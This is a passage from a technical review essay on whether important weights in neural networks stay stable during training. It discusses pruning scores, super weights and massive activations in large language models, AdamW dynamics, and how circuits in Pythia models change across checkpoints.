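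Neither study measured stability, but interference is one reason it could be misleading. Training can't remove a harmful virtual weight without changing parameters that useful connections also depend on, so the harmful weight could stay stable because those connections keep its parameters in place.

### What pruning can and can't test

Researchers more often judge a score by its results in pruning. They delete the lowest-scoring weights all at once and see how well the network still works. This tests only which weights the ranking places in the deleted group, not their order within either group. With ten weights, five of them deleted, 14,400 different rankings would give the same five deletions.

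Accurate scores can also lead to bad pruning, because a perfect one-at-a-time score would delete both of the redundant weights in the switch example.

Conversely, a score can prune well with no information about individual weights. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tested four scores on untrained image classifiers: magnitude, SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow, which uses no data and estimates how strongly each weight connects the network's inputs to its outputs. All four generally did better than random pruning. For example, VGG-16 could still train to full accuracy with up to 59% of its weights removed by SNIP, but with only up to 20% removed at random.

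Frankle and colleagues then randomly shuffled each mask within its layer, which changed which weights were removed but not how many. The networks trained as well as before, or better. The scores were therefore useful for setting how many weights to remove from each layer, but using them to pick individual weights added nothing. Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, found that shuffling hardly changed the distribution of the remaining weights in each layer, which may be why it did no harm.

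Magnitude pruning after training did worse with shuffled masks, so magnitude in trained networks carries information about particular weights. SNIP and SynFlow also became sensitive to shuffling when Frankle and colleagues applied them after some training. Any claim that stability is a good pruning score should be tested with the same control, because average movement can differ between layers, and a stability mask might do well only because it deletes more weights from the right layers.

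Retraining further obscures how well the scores predict a weight's importance. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) compared the scores of deleted weights with accuracy after retraining. The Kendall correlation, another measure of agreement between rankings, was −0.006 for magnitude and 0.046 for a gradient score, neither distinguishable from zero. The remaining weights had apparently made up for most of the difference between good and bad choices of which weights to delete.

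There isn't always one correct set of weights to find. *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning* (2021) describes networks that started from identical weights but saw the training data in different orders. Magnitude pruning removed some weights in one run and kept them in another. A weight's importance can therefore depend on chance factors in training, such as data order, as well as on its place in the network.

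### Pruning large language models

Pruning methods for large language models usually skip full retraining, so the choice of which weights to remove matters more. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) reports results for Llama 2 in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 6 corresponds to guessing evenly among six tokens.

| Model and share of weights deleted | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
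| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion weights, 50% | 14.90 | 6.31 | 6.09 |
| 7 billion weights, 70% | about 52,000 | 60.12 | 15.89 |
| 70 billion weights, 50% | 4.99 | 3.91 | 3.81 |
| 70 billion weights, 70% | about 1,500 | 8.75 | 6.72 |

Deleting the 70% of weights with the smallest magnitudes makes the smaller Llama 2 model predict tokens worse than guessing uniformly from its 32,000-token vocabulary. Wanda, which scores each weight by its magnitude times the size of its input, prevents most of this damage. Magnitude alone is therefore a weak baseline for language models, and a stability score that beats it might still do worse than Wanda.

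The gap between Wanda and SparseGPT is harder to interpret, because SparseGPT also adjusts the weights it keeps. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026), Wanda was slightly ahead on the smaller Llama 2 model at 50% sparsity (perplexity 6.92 against 7.00) but far behind at 70% (77 against 28). *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) reports that simple corrections to the remaining weights improved most models without changing which weights were deleted. So part of the damage from pruning comes from changing the scale of a layer's outputs, and a lower perplexity doesn't necessarily mean that a method chose better weights to delete.

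*Scalpel and Brush* notes that the result also depends on the sample text and the share deleted from each layer. Differences like these make published pruning results hard to compare. Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021) found this problem throughout the more than 300 papers they surveyed in *Sparsity in Deep Learning*.

Gradients can be a particularly poor guide to the importance of whole layers. *PALS* (2026) tested ways of dividing deletions among the layers of a language model. Setting each layer's share at random, within five percentage points of the target, gave a perplexity of 24.37 (lower is better). Gradient saliency gave 38.61, and gradient size gave 47.32.

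*PALS* offers two explanations, which it calls speculative. One is that gradients describe the effect of small changes to weights, and deleting half of a layer is a large change. The other is that a layer may have small gradients because it has finished learning, so pruning by gradient score would delete too much from layers that the model needs. If the second explanation is right, those layers would barely move near the end of training under plain gradient descent, and stability would identify importance that gradient scores miss. The experiment doesn't show whether this happens, because it did not measure how far the layers' weights moved.

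## What do the few weights whose removal breaks a language model show?

Deleting one weight from a large language model usually changes almost nothing, but there are a few weights whose removal leaves the model unable to write sensible text. If training keeps important weights stable, the effect should be easiest to see in these few.

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) named the few weights whose removal breaks a language model "super weights". In their main example, deleting one of Llama-7B's 7 billion weights raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211 and halved average accuracy on seven standard tests, from 70.1% to 35.1%. Deleting the 7,000 largest other weights instead, some of them larger than the super weight, lowered accuracy only to 69.2%. After the words "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability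 of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top guess was "the", at 9.0%.

### How one run of the model finds a super weight

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, which reads from the residual stream and writes back to it. The last matrix in the block, usually named down_proj, does the writing. Each number in the stream is a channel, and what the block adds to channel j is a sum over the matrix's inputs:

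output j = sum over k of (input k × weight jk)

Yu and colleagues run the model on a single prompt and record the largest input and output of every down_proj matrix. In Llama-7B, both spike in layer 2 (counting from zero), at input channel 7003 and output channel 3968. Each output is a sum of inputs times weights. If one term is far larger than the rest, the output is roughly that input times its weight, so the super weight must be in row 3968 and column 7003. They remove it and repeat the search until the largest spikes have mostly gone.

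Most of the models examined had three or fewer super weights, and none had more than six. Super weights in the same model often write to the same channel. For example, all three in Llama-30B write to channel 5633, and both in OLMo-1B write to channel 1764.

The resulting spike is a massive activation, a number in the residual stream hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. Each block adds its output to the stream, so the spike stays there until a later block cancels it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or two early blocks create massive activations and that blocks near the end add nearly equal values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, they traced the spike to the second layer's feed-forward block, where Yu and colleagues had found the model's super weight.

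A super weight can't produce the spike alone, because its input must already be large. Before down_proj, the block computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the two sums behind the spike use nearly parallel sets of weights, so their product is close to a square. If each sum is 30, the product is 900, which a large entry in down_proj then amplifies. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an earlier explanation of massive activations holds for only a small number of models, so the details may differ in other models.

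Massive activations appear only at a few tokens, often the first one in the text. These tokens also tend to be attention sinks, which receive much of the model's attention regardless of their meaning. Whether the massive activations cause the sinks depends on the architecture, according to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026).

The massive activation accounts for only part of a super weight's effect. When Yu and colleagues deleted the weight but restored the activation, average accuracy rose from 35% to 50%, recovering about 42% of the loss. That figure may be too high, because two of the seven test scores in this condition match the intact model's to two decimal places, even though perplexity was still 721. On the other five tests, the recovery was 31%.

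Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their feed-forward blocks for each token, seem to show a similar pattern in whole blocks rather than single weights. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of these blocks are crucial to the model.

### A weight can be essential without having to hold its value

Yu and colleagues also multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3. Setting one to zero broke the model, but in every model size they tried, at least one factor above 1 improved accuracy very slightly.

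Normalization may explain the difference. Before each block reads the residual stream, the model rescales the whole list of numbers to a standard overall size. In this invented example, a stream has 4,096 channels, one of them contains a spike, and the others have a typical size of 1:

| Size of spike | Spike after rescaling | Other channels after rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,100 | 63.9 | 0.058 |
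| 1,000 | 63.9 | 0.064 |
| 250 | 62.0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Raising the spike by 10% hardly changes what the next block reads. Removing it makes every other channel about sixteen times as large. (In Llama-7B, deleting the super weight cut the spike by 75%, which in this example would make the others about four times as large.)

Deleting a super weight can therefore do extreme damage even if nudging it has little effect. The theory in the second section links stability to curvature, which measures the effect of nudging. Even with constant gradient noise, the case most favourable to stability, the theory doesn't predict that a weight will stay stable just because deleting it would break the model.

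*Superweight Surgery*, an independent replication posted online, tested whether retraining could compensate for a deleted super weight. Deleting one from OLMo-1B raised perplexity from 17.4 to 2,884. The experimenter then froze the model and trained only a correction to the matrix row that had contained the weight. After 400 steps, perplexity had fallen to 25.2, reversing 93% of the increase in log-loss. The correction was spread over many entries in the row instead of restoring the deleted weight. The model needed the weight's function, but a different set of weights could supply most of it.

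A language model may not need the spike if it learns without one. Sun and colleagues report that changing the normalization can suppress these massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text.

### The largest weights are often harmless to delete

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletion test on ten models. In five, they zeroed the coordinates that Yu and colleagues had found from activation spikes. In the other five, they zeroed the two weights with the largest magnitudes. These are some of the results:

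| Model | How they chose the weights | Weights zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | Activation spikes | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 |
| OLMo-7B | Activation spikes | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 |
| Phi-3-mini | Activation spikes | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Magnitude | 2 | 9.51 | 9.51 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Magnitude | 2 | 12.21 | 12.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Magnitude | 2 | 24.08 | 24.04 |

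All five models in the first group broke, and none in the second group changed measurably. Large magnitude was not enough to make weights critical to a model. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B had a magnitude of 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B.

Subramanian and colleagues also conclude that not every language model has weights like these. Their experiment can't show that, because they did not search for activation spikes in any of the five models where deletion had no effect. Those models may have super weights that are not their largest weights, as Llama-7B does.

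### Training only the "super weights"

If a few weights matter so much, adjusting just those might be an efficient way to teach a model a new task. To test this, Subramanian and colleagues trained only the chosen weights of OLMo-1B on multiple-choice science questions, where guessing gets about 25% right.

| What they trained | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.65% |
| 100 "super weights" | 25.30% |
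| 4,096 "super weights" | 26.30% |
| 4,096 random weights in down_proj matrices | 64.18% |
| A low-rank (LoRA) correction to down_proj matrices | 68.77% |

Training the neighbouring weights as well, up to 36,864 in total, did not help. The loss on the training questions fell, but perplexity on held-out text soared. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the collapse is specific to super weights, because training the same number of randomly chosen weights improved the model.

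But it is unclear which weights Subramanian and colleagues trained. In their methods section and the caption of their results table, they describe ranking weights by magnitude. In their limitations section, they instead say the training experiments used the activation-spike coordinates from Yu and colleagues, who list only two for OLMo-1B. Their own search over 1,000 passages found only 58 positions that produced the largest spikes. Neither list is long enough for even the smallest run, which trained 100 weights. Most of the 4,096 weights must have come from somewhere else, presumably the magnitude ranking.

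The experiment therefore mainly tests large weights, which the same researchers found they could delete without harm in five other models. The random control is also flawed because it used one seed and all its weights were in down_proj matrices, while only 52% of the 100 largest weights were.

The result is still evidence about the effects of nudging weights. With about 2,250 training questions, batches of 16 and three passes through the data, the run had roughly 420 steps. At a learning rate of 0.0001, AdamW could move each weight by up to about 0.04. The chosen weights moved by 8.19% of their value on average. If the random weights moved about as far in absolute terms, which Subramanian and colleagues don't report, small changes to thousands of large weights do far more harm than changes of the same size to thousands of ordinary ones. That would agree with the nudging experiments on image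 classifiers in the previous section, but it would not show that large weights change little when the whole network is training.

### Did these weights stay stable during fine-tuning?

Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B with LoRA and report that the average magnitude of its super weights fell by only 0.03%, and that all of them stayed in the top 1% by magnitude.

However, LoRA in this run changed only the attention matrices. Most of the super weights are in down_proj, which was frozen, so training could not have changed them whether or not the model depended on them. The −0.03% figure is therefore very weak evidence about what training preserves.

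A second comparison has a similar flaw. The paper reports an average change of 0.15% at super-weight positions under LoRA, compared with 8.19% when the super weights are trained directly. But the 0.15% comes from weights in the attention matrices that have no special role and only share row and column numbers with super weights in down_proj. One of the two super weights that Yu and colleagues found in OLMo-1B has no counterpart in those matrices, because it is in column 8041 and they have only 2,048 columns.

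Yu and colleagues offer somewhat better evidence. In Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B, they found each model's super weights at the same coordinates before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The same weights kept their role, though the researchers don't report how much the values changed.

### The argument that AdamW protects super weights

Subramanian and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect super weights to be stable. If a super weight's input is M times as large as the other inputs to its row, its gradient is M times as large as those of the other weights in the row, and its curvature is M² times as large. An optimizer that divided the gradient by the curvature would therefore move the super weight only 1/M as far as the others.

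AdamW instead divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical size, which is also 50 times as large for the super weight, so the super weight takes steps about as big as its neighbours'. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the high curvature still constrains the weight, because overshooting raises the loss much more.

That reply supports a weaker conclusion. High curvature makes AdamW's steps reverse direction sooner, though it doesn't shorten them. In the second section's formula for AdamW, late variance is proportional to the gradient noise divided by the curvature. If the noise grows as M and the curvature as M², a super weight with M = 50 would have a fiftieth of its neighbours' late variance.

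Their measurements give little support to the assumption about curvature. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they compared candidate super weights with random weights from the same matrices. The large inputs in most layers were 5 to 10 times the average, so under the assumption the candidates' curvature should have been 25 to 100 times as high. The median ratio of a candidate's curvature to that of its paired random weight was 0.86, so more than half the candidates had the lower curvature. A few candidates with ratios up to 74.5 raised the mean to 2.48. In a separate test that nudged the weights, the median candidate was only 1.09 times as sensitive as a random weight.

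Subramanian and colleagues read these results as confirming the trend and attribute the shortfall partly to noisy estimates of curvature. But they did not check whether deleting the candidates harms this model, so many may not be super weights. And if normalization makes the exact size of a spike unimportant, even real super weights may not have high curvature.

### Outlier weights over the course of training

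The super weights already exist when fine-tuning starts, so we need checkpoints from pretraining to find out whether they stay stable while a model is learning.

Merrill (2024), in *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, studied the version of OLMo-7B in which Yu and colleagues found super weights. During pretraining, the typical weight shrank while the largest weights moved further from the median. Merrill compared the maximum with the median at each checkpoint, so the largest weight could have been a different one each time.

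*A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026) describes a similar separation. In feed-forward matrices, isolated large weights grew apart from the rest during training, while the distribution of the other magnitudes kept nearly the same shape. Despite that steady shape, these matrices ended far from their starting values in five Pythia models. An outlier that grew quickly and then levelled off would be one of the least stable weights by net displacement from the start, but would look steady over the rest of training. Ding calls these outliers "super-weights", but the harmless deletions in Qwen and Gemma show that size alone isn't enough to call a weight important.

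### How massive activations grow

Researchers have followed massive activations through training in more detail than the weights that produce them. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median in nine Pythia models. The models had no massive activations at initialization. By the end of training, the highest ratio was 83 in the smallest model and 3,200 in the largest.

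One formula fitted the ratio in all 188 layers well, with an average R² of 0.984 (1 would be a perfect fit):

ratio = A × e^(−κx) × log(x) + K, where x = γ × step + t₀

A sets the height of the curve, K its baseline, and γ and t₀ its timescale, while κ determines whether the ratio turns down. The ratio was still climbing slowly in the middle layers when training ended, but in the first and last few layers it peaked early and then fell. Five adjustable parameters per layer can fit many smooth curves, so the law describes the growth well but doesn't explain it.

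The ratio can also rise while the largest activation shrinks. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, trained a model with 51 million weights in which the ratio in one layer rose throughout training to about 400. The massive activation peaked around step 20,000 of 40,000 and then shrank, but the ratio kept rising because the median shrank faster.

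### The same channels stay on top

McClendon and colleagues also asked which channels carry the massive activations. In Pythia-410m, the three channels with the largest activations at the end of training had held the top three ranks since about step 4,000 of 143,000. The rest of the ranking was less stable. At step 8,000, its Spearman correlation with the final ranking was only about 0.5 to 0.7, and a channel that had held fourth place later collapsed.

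Chance seems to determine which channels win. The three winners were 357, 130 and 966, the same three that *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* lists for Pythia. Two other training runs of Pythia-410m, with the same design but different random seeds, had different winners: 110, 345 and 27 in one, and 424, 584 and 216 in the other.

Channels like these matter, at least as a group. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) zeroed the six largest activations in Pythia-160M, and accuracy fell from 41.2% to 21.1%. Zeroing six random activations left it at 40.6%. In Pythia-410m at step 16,000, McClendon and colleagues found that removing any one of the three winning channels lowered attention to the sink token by at most 0.015. Removing all three lowered it by 0.08, which is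 more than the individual effects combined, so the channels partly compensate for one another.

The channels' ranks stayed the same, but their sizes changed a lot. Between step 16,000 and the end of training, the three top-ranked channels grew and then declined slightly, while most of the channels below them shrank. The top three channels' share of the sink token's squared size rose from 55% to 99%.

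### Growth against decay

McClendon and colleagues explain the rise and peak as a balance between AdamW's updates and weight decay. Many weights write to a given channel. Call the whole list of them w, their gradient after AdamW's rescaling g, and the strength of weight decay λ. The maintaining force is

force = −(w · g) / (length of w)²

This force is the rate at which the gradient lengthens the list of weights, w, as a fraction of its length, so we can compare it directly with λ. The weights grow if the force is above λ and shrink if it is below. For example, if w has length 10 and the rescaled gradient pushes it outwards by 0.2, the force is 0.02, so the weights grow when λ = 0.01. If the push stays at 0.2, they stop growing at length 20, where the force has fallen to 0.01.

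For the large channels in Pythia-410m, the force from the raw gradient was about 0.0001, a hundredth of λ. After a rescaling that approximates AdamW's, it was above 0.01, while for random channels it stayed near zero. This fits the second section's point that under AdamW, weak but consistent gradients can counteract weight decay. Looking only at raw gradients would wrongly suggest that nothing was counteracting decay in these weights.

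The force directly measures how strongly training maintains a channel, but its values at steps 16,000 to 48,000 still didn't predict which of the large channels would survive. The values for channels that survived overlapped with those for channels that later collapsed, and one channel that survived had a negative force on held-out text.

In the 51-million-weight model, McClendon and colleagues varied the decay λ from 0.05 to 0.4. The peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, so quadrupling the decay roughly halved the peak. The balance gives this result if the outward push is c/m, where m is the activation's size and c is a constant, because setting c/m equal to λm gives m = √(c/λ). They chose the 1/m rule because it fits these peaks, so the match isn't an independent test of the theory.

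A more direct test started from a checkpoint near the peak. The median activation kept growing without weight decay but fell by 11% with it, even at a constant learning rate. The massive activation was noisier and levelled off. Its size therefore depends partly on the training settings, and a different weight decay coefficient λ would have given it a different value in the same role.

Training resists sudden changes to large channels. When McClendon and colleagues doubled the weights writing to the largest channel in the small model, 300 more training steps removed 73% of the resulting excess in the token's overall size. When they enlarged the top 16 channels together by an equivalent amount, training removed 71%. A small random channel moved only about 20% of the way back. Like the ball returning to the bottom of the bowl, the overall size of the token's activations moves back toward its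 earlier value, but no particular channel has to keep its own value.

### Rank persistence, and what it leaves out about single weights

Persistent rank is a much better guide to these channels than constant value. In Pythia-410m, a search for values that had stopped changing would have missed them, because they kept growing long after step 4,000. A search for channels that stayed near the top would have found them very early, along with the fourth-place channel that later collapsed. But these channels are also the largest in the finished model, so anyone can find them by running it once. None of these experiments shows that persistent rank provides any information beyond final size.

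A channel's stability is also weak evidence that any individual weight writing to it is stable. In Pythia-410m, about 123,000 weights write to each channel across the 24 layers, and a channel could keep its rank while many of those weights changed theirs. Even the total size of the weights doesn't reliably track the activation. In the small model, the combined length of the weights writing to the massive activation's channel rose from 10.8 to 11.5 while the activation fell by about a fifth.

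None of these studies took a weight already known to break its model when deleted and tracked its value through pretraining. The coordinates of four candidate weights in OLMo-7B are public, as are the model's pretraining checkpoints, so this measurement would mostly require reading four numbers from each checkpoint.

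## Do the parts that circuit analysis finds stay the same during training?

Circuit analysis looks for the parts of a language model that produce a particular behaviour. Most of the parts it finds are attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. If important parts stay the same during training, a circuit should keep the same heads from when the model learns the behaviour until training ends. Researchers who checked public checkpoints found that many of the heads change.

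### How researchers find a circuit

The most studied example is a task about names. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a model should predict "Mary". Researchers pair this sentence with a counterfactual one, such as the same sentence with "Mary gave" instead of "John gave", for which the answer is "John". A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. Researchers usually measure success as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

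Activation patching tests one part at a time. The researcher runs the model on the counterfactual sentence and saves one head's output. They then run it on the original sentence, replace that head's output with the saved one, and measure the change in the logit difference. If the difference falls from 3 to 1, the head's effect is 2. Each part needs its own run, so the method becomes too slow for large models, especially when researchers test every connection between parts.

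Attribution patching estimates all these effects from a fixed number of runs:

estimated effect = gradient × (counterfactual activation − original activation)

This is the same first-order approximation as gradient saliency, applied to an activation instead of a weight. A more accurate version, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the two inputs.

Finally, researchers check whether the highest-scoring parts are enough. They replace everything outside the proposed circuit with counterfactual activations and measure faithfulness:

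faithfulness = (circuit − everything replaced) / (full model − everything replaced)

If the logit difference is 4 for the full model, −4 for the fully replaced model and 2.4 for the circuit, faithfulness is (2.4 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.8.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared ways of finding circuits on four tasks in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They measured the average gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over many circuit sizes, so lower is better. They also trained a network to contain a known circuit and tested whether each method ranked the true connections above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1 on this test, and guessing scores 0.5 on average.

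| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Gap: names, GPT-2 | Gap: names, Qwen-2.5 | Gap: multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Exact patching did best on GPT-2 but much worse than its approximations elsewhere. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because exact patching is so slow. They also point out that it tests each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many are replaced together. This is the redundancy problem from the earlier sections, and it means that a good benchmark score doesn't show that an approximation matches real interventions.

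### How far the approximation misses

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, made the direct comparison. For the five parts with the largest true effects, they measured the average error of each estimate as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also tried adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, either once or in five smaller steps. These are some of the results:

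| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five smaller corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

Across 14 combinations of model and task, plain attribution patching had errors of 7% to 69%. Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responds to a changed activation. The curvature of that whole response was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the part itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so a correction based only on the part's own nonlinearity made the estimates worse. In Pythia-410M on the names task, the activations changed so much that a single correction overshot.

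Attribution patching can rank parts fairly well even when it makes large errors in the sizes of their effects. The highest Kendall correlation between estimated and true rankings that Zhang and Wang report is 0.72, for Gemma-2-2B on facts, where the error in effect sizes was 52%. The lowest is 0.35, for Pythia-410M. The method can still badly misrank individual heads. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest true effect on the names task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th.

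Methods may agree less about other kinds of parts. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares a newer method's rankings with those of several older ones and finds that most of the disagreement is about feed-forward blocks. A part near the cutoff can therefore enter or leave a published circuit when the method changes, even if the model stays the same.

### The same algorithm with different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits throughout the training of five Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 2.8 billion weights. Each model has 154 checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens of text. They used four tasks:

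- **Names:** the task described above.
- **Years:** after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should predict a number above 32.
- **Pronouns:** after "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't", models tend to predict "he".
- **Verbs:** after "The keys on the cabinet", the model should predict "are" and not "is".

At each checkpoint, they scored every connection with integrated gradients and kept the smallest set of top-scoring connections that reached at least 80% of the full model's performance. They also scored heads for specific behaviours, such as copying a name from earlier in the text (name-mover heads) or raising the score of "Friday" after "Thursday" (successor heads).

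In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The main successor head, head 9 in layer 5, lost that behaviour towards the end of training, as head 0 in layer 11 showed more of it. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly level throughout. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair, in which some heads compensate for others, may be part of the reason, but they did not test this.

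A head can stay in a circuit while its job changes. The former name mover, head 6 in layer 4, is still in the names circuit at the end of training, but the circuit diagram now shows it as one of the induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

The algorithm for the names task was much steadier than the heads. It has three steps:

1. Induction heads, and in larger models also heads that detect repeated words, provide information about the repeated name.
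2. A second group of heads uses this information to steer the name movers away from the repeated name.
3. The name movers copy the other name, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

For each step of the circuit, Tigges and colleagues calculated how much of the total effect of all the heads that could contribute came from the expected kinds of head. In the four models with at least 160 million weights, this share was generally above 50%, and it was above 70% for the circuit's last step. It never changed dramatically after the circuit formed.

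This test groups heads by kind, so one name mover can replace another without changing the result. Other mechanisms may also be involved, because heads outside the expected groups sometimes account for a large part of a step. In the one family of models tested, the same kinds of head kept doing most of the computation for a simple task.

### How much circuit membership changes

Tigges and colleagues compared whole circuits using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 20 parts each and share 15, their similarity is 15/25, or 0.6, although only a quarter of each circuit's parts are missing from the other.

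They plotted this similarity over training but did not summarize it as a single number. Circuits in larger models kept more of their parts and had fewer sudden changes, while those in the two smallest models were more volatile. The circuit for pronouns changed substantially even late in training. Circuits became more similar to the final circuit over time but still swapped parts from one checkpoint to the next.

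The curve was smoother when the comparison gave more weight to connections with higher scores. This suggests that many of the parts that entered and left the circuit were minor ones near the cutoff.

Some of the turnover may also be measurement error. Zhang and Wang found that on the names task in Pythia-410M, one of the models in this study, integrated gradients reduced the error only from 22% to 17%. Unlike Tigges and colleagues, they applied the method to each head separately, so the figure is only a rough guide. The dataset for the names task also had only 70 examples.

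The evidence that heads change function is stronger because it doesn't depend on these estimates. To score a name mover, Tigges and colleagues multiplied the model's internal representation of a name by the head's own matrices and checked whether the name was among the top five predictions. If that score drops sharply, the calculation that copies names has changed.

A function can therefore stay stable while the parts that perform it change. In Pythia-160M, a head that acted as a name mover at 10 billion training tokens no longer did so at 100 billion. A search limited to parts that had kept the same role since early in training would have missed the successor head, which emerged near the end.

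Tigges and colleagues did not measure how far any weights moved, so it is harder to say what their finding implies for single weights. Each head in Pythia-160M has about 200,000 weights, and changes to a small share of them might be enough to change its role. Some of the measured change could also come from outside the head, since the score for name movers also depends on the embeddings, the first feed-forward block and the output matrix. The changes in heads' roles are evidence against assuming that important weights stay still, but we can't tell from them how many of those weights moved.

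### Heads that differ between random seeds

Stability can also mean that the same head appears again when researchers retrain a model from different random starting weights. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 kinds of small language model, most of them 50 times. For each head, they recorded how strongly it attended from every token to every earlier token in 100 prompts. They then found the most similar head in the same layer of every other run, and defined a head's stability as its average similarity to these matches.

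Attention heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Training with AdamW instead of Adam made heads in the deeper models more alike between runs, with little change in performance. The residual stream, which all the heads write to, was more consistent than the heads.

Bali and colleagues then deleted heads one at a time and measured the rise in perplexity. In deeper layers, the heads that varied most between runs tended to matter more than other heads in the same layer. The stability hypothesis would predict the opposite, but this evidence is weak. Bali and colleagues call the correlations within layers "small and somewhat noisy", and each layer in these models has only 8 to 16 heads. With 8 heads, two unrelated quantities would typically have a correlation about 0.38 above or below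 zero by chance.

The measure also favours heads with common attention patterns. A head that always attends to the previous word will have a close match in almost any run, while a head with an unusual pattern may not. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers were also the least like their neighbours in the same model. Their result could therefore mean that heads with unusual functions are harder to replace.

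This is stability across random seeds, which doesn't measure how much a head changes during training. A head could settle after 1,000 steps and never change again, yet have no counterpart in another run. Similarly, the channels that carry massive activations keep their ranks from early in a run but differ from seed to seed. Conversely, every run could go through the same large changes and end with matching heads.

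### Circuits made of single weights

A head is a large unit for a question about weights. In an ordinary language model, researchers can't easily trace a behaviour to individual weights, because most behaviours depend on many weights and most weights contribute to many behaviours. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by training models on Python code with most of the weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each connection in a circuit is then a single weight.

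A sparse model and an ordinary dense one predicted text equally well, but the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average across 20 simple tasks. One circuit, which matches a string's closing quotation mark (single or double) to the opening one, needs just nine weights. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model predicts the closing mark.

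These models would be well suited to testing whether important weights are stable, but their training method complicates the test. After each AdamW step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. A zeroed weight starts the next step from zero, so it stays at zero unless a single update makes it large enough to be kept. Once training has settled, the most stable weights by almost any measure should therefore be the zeros, which contribute nothing to the model's output.

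A fair test would have to leave out the zeros and compare the surviving weights with one another. Even then, it would be hard to separate magnitude from importance, because the training rule chooses which weights to keep by their magnitude.

### Are the small circuits real?

To find these circuits, Gao and colleagues trained a mask to keep as few neurons and channels as possible while the remaining network could still solve the task. They fixed every deleted part at its average activation. A search like this could assemble a circuit that solves the task in a way the full model doesn't. In an experiment discussed in the third section, a mask alone was enough to make an untrained network recognize most handwritten digits.

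Drori took up this concern in a 2026 post, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that replacing parts with their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness, and say that full confidence requires stricter tests.

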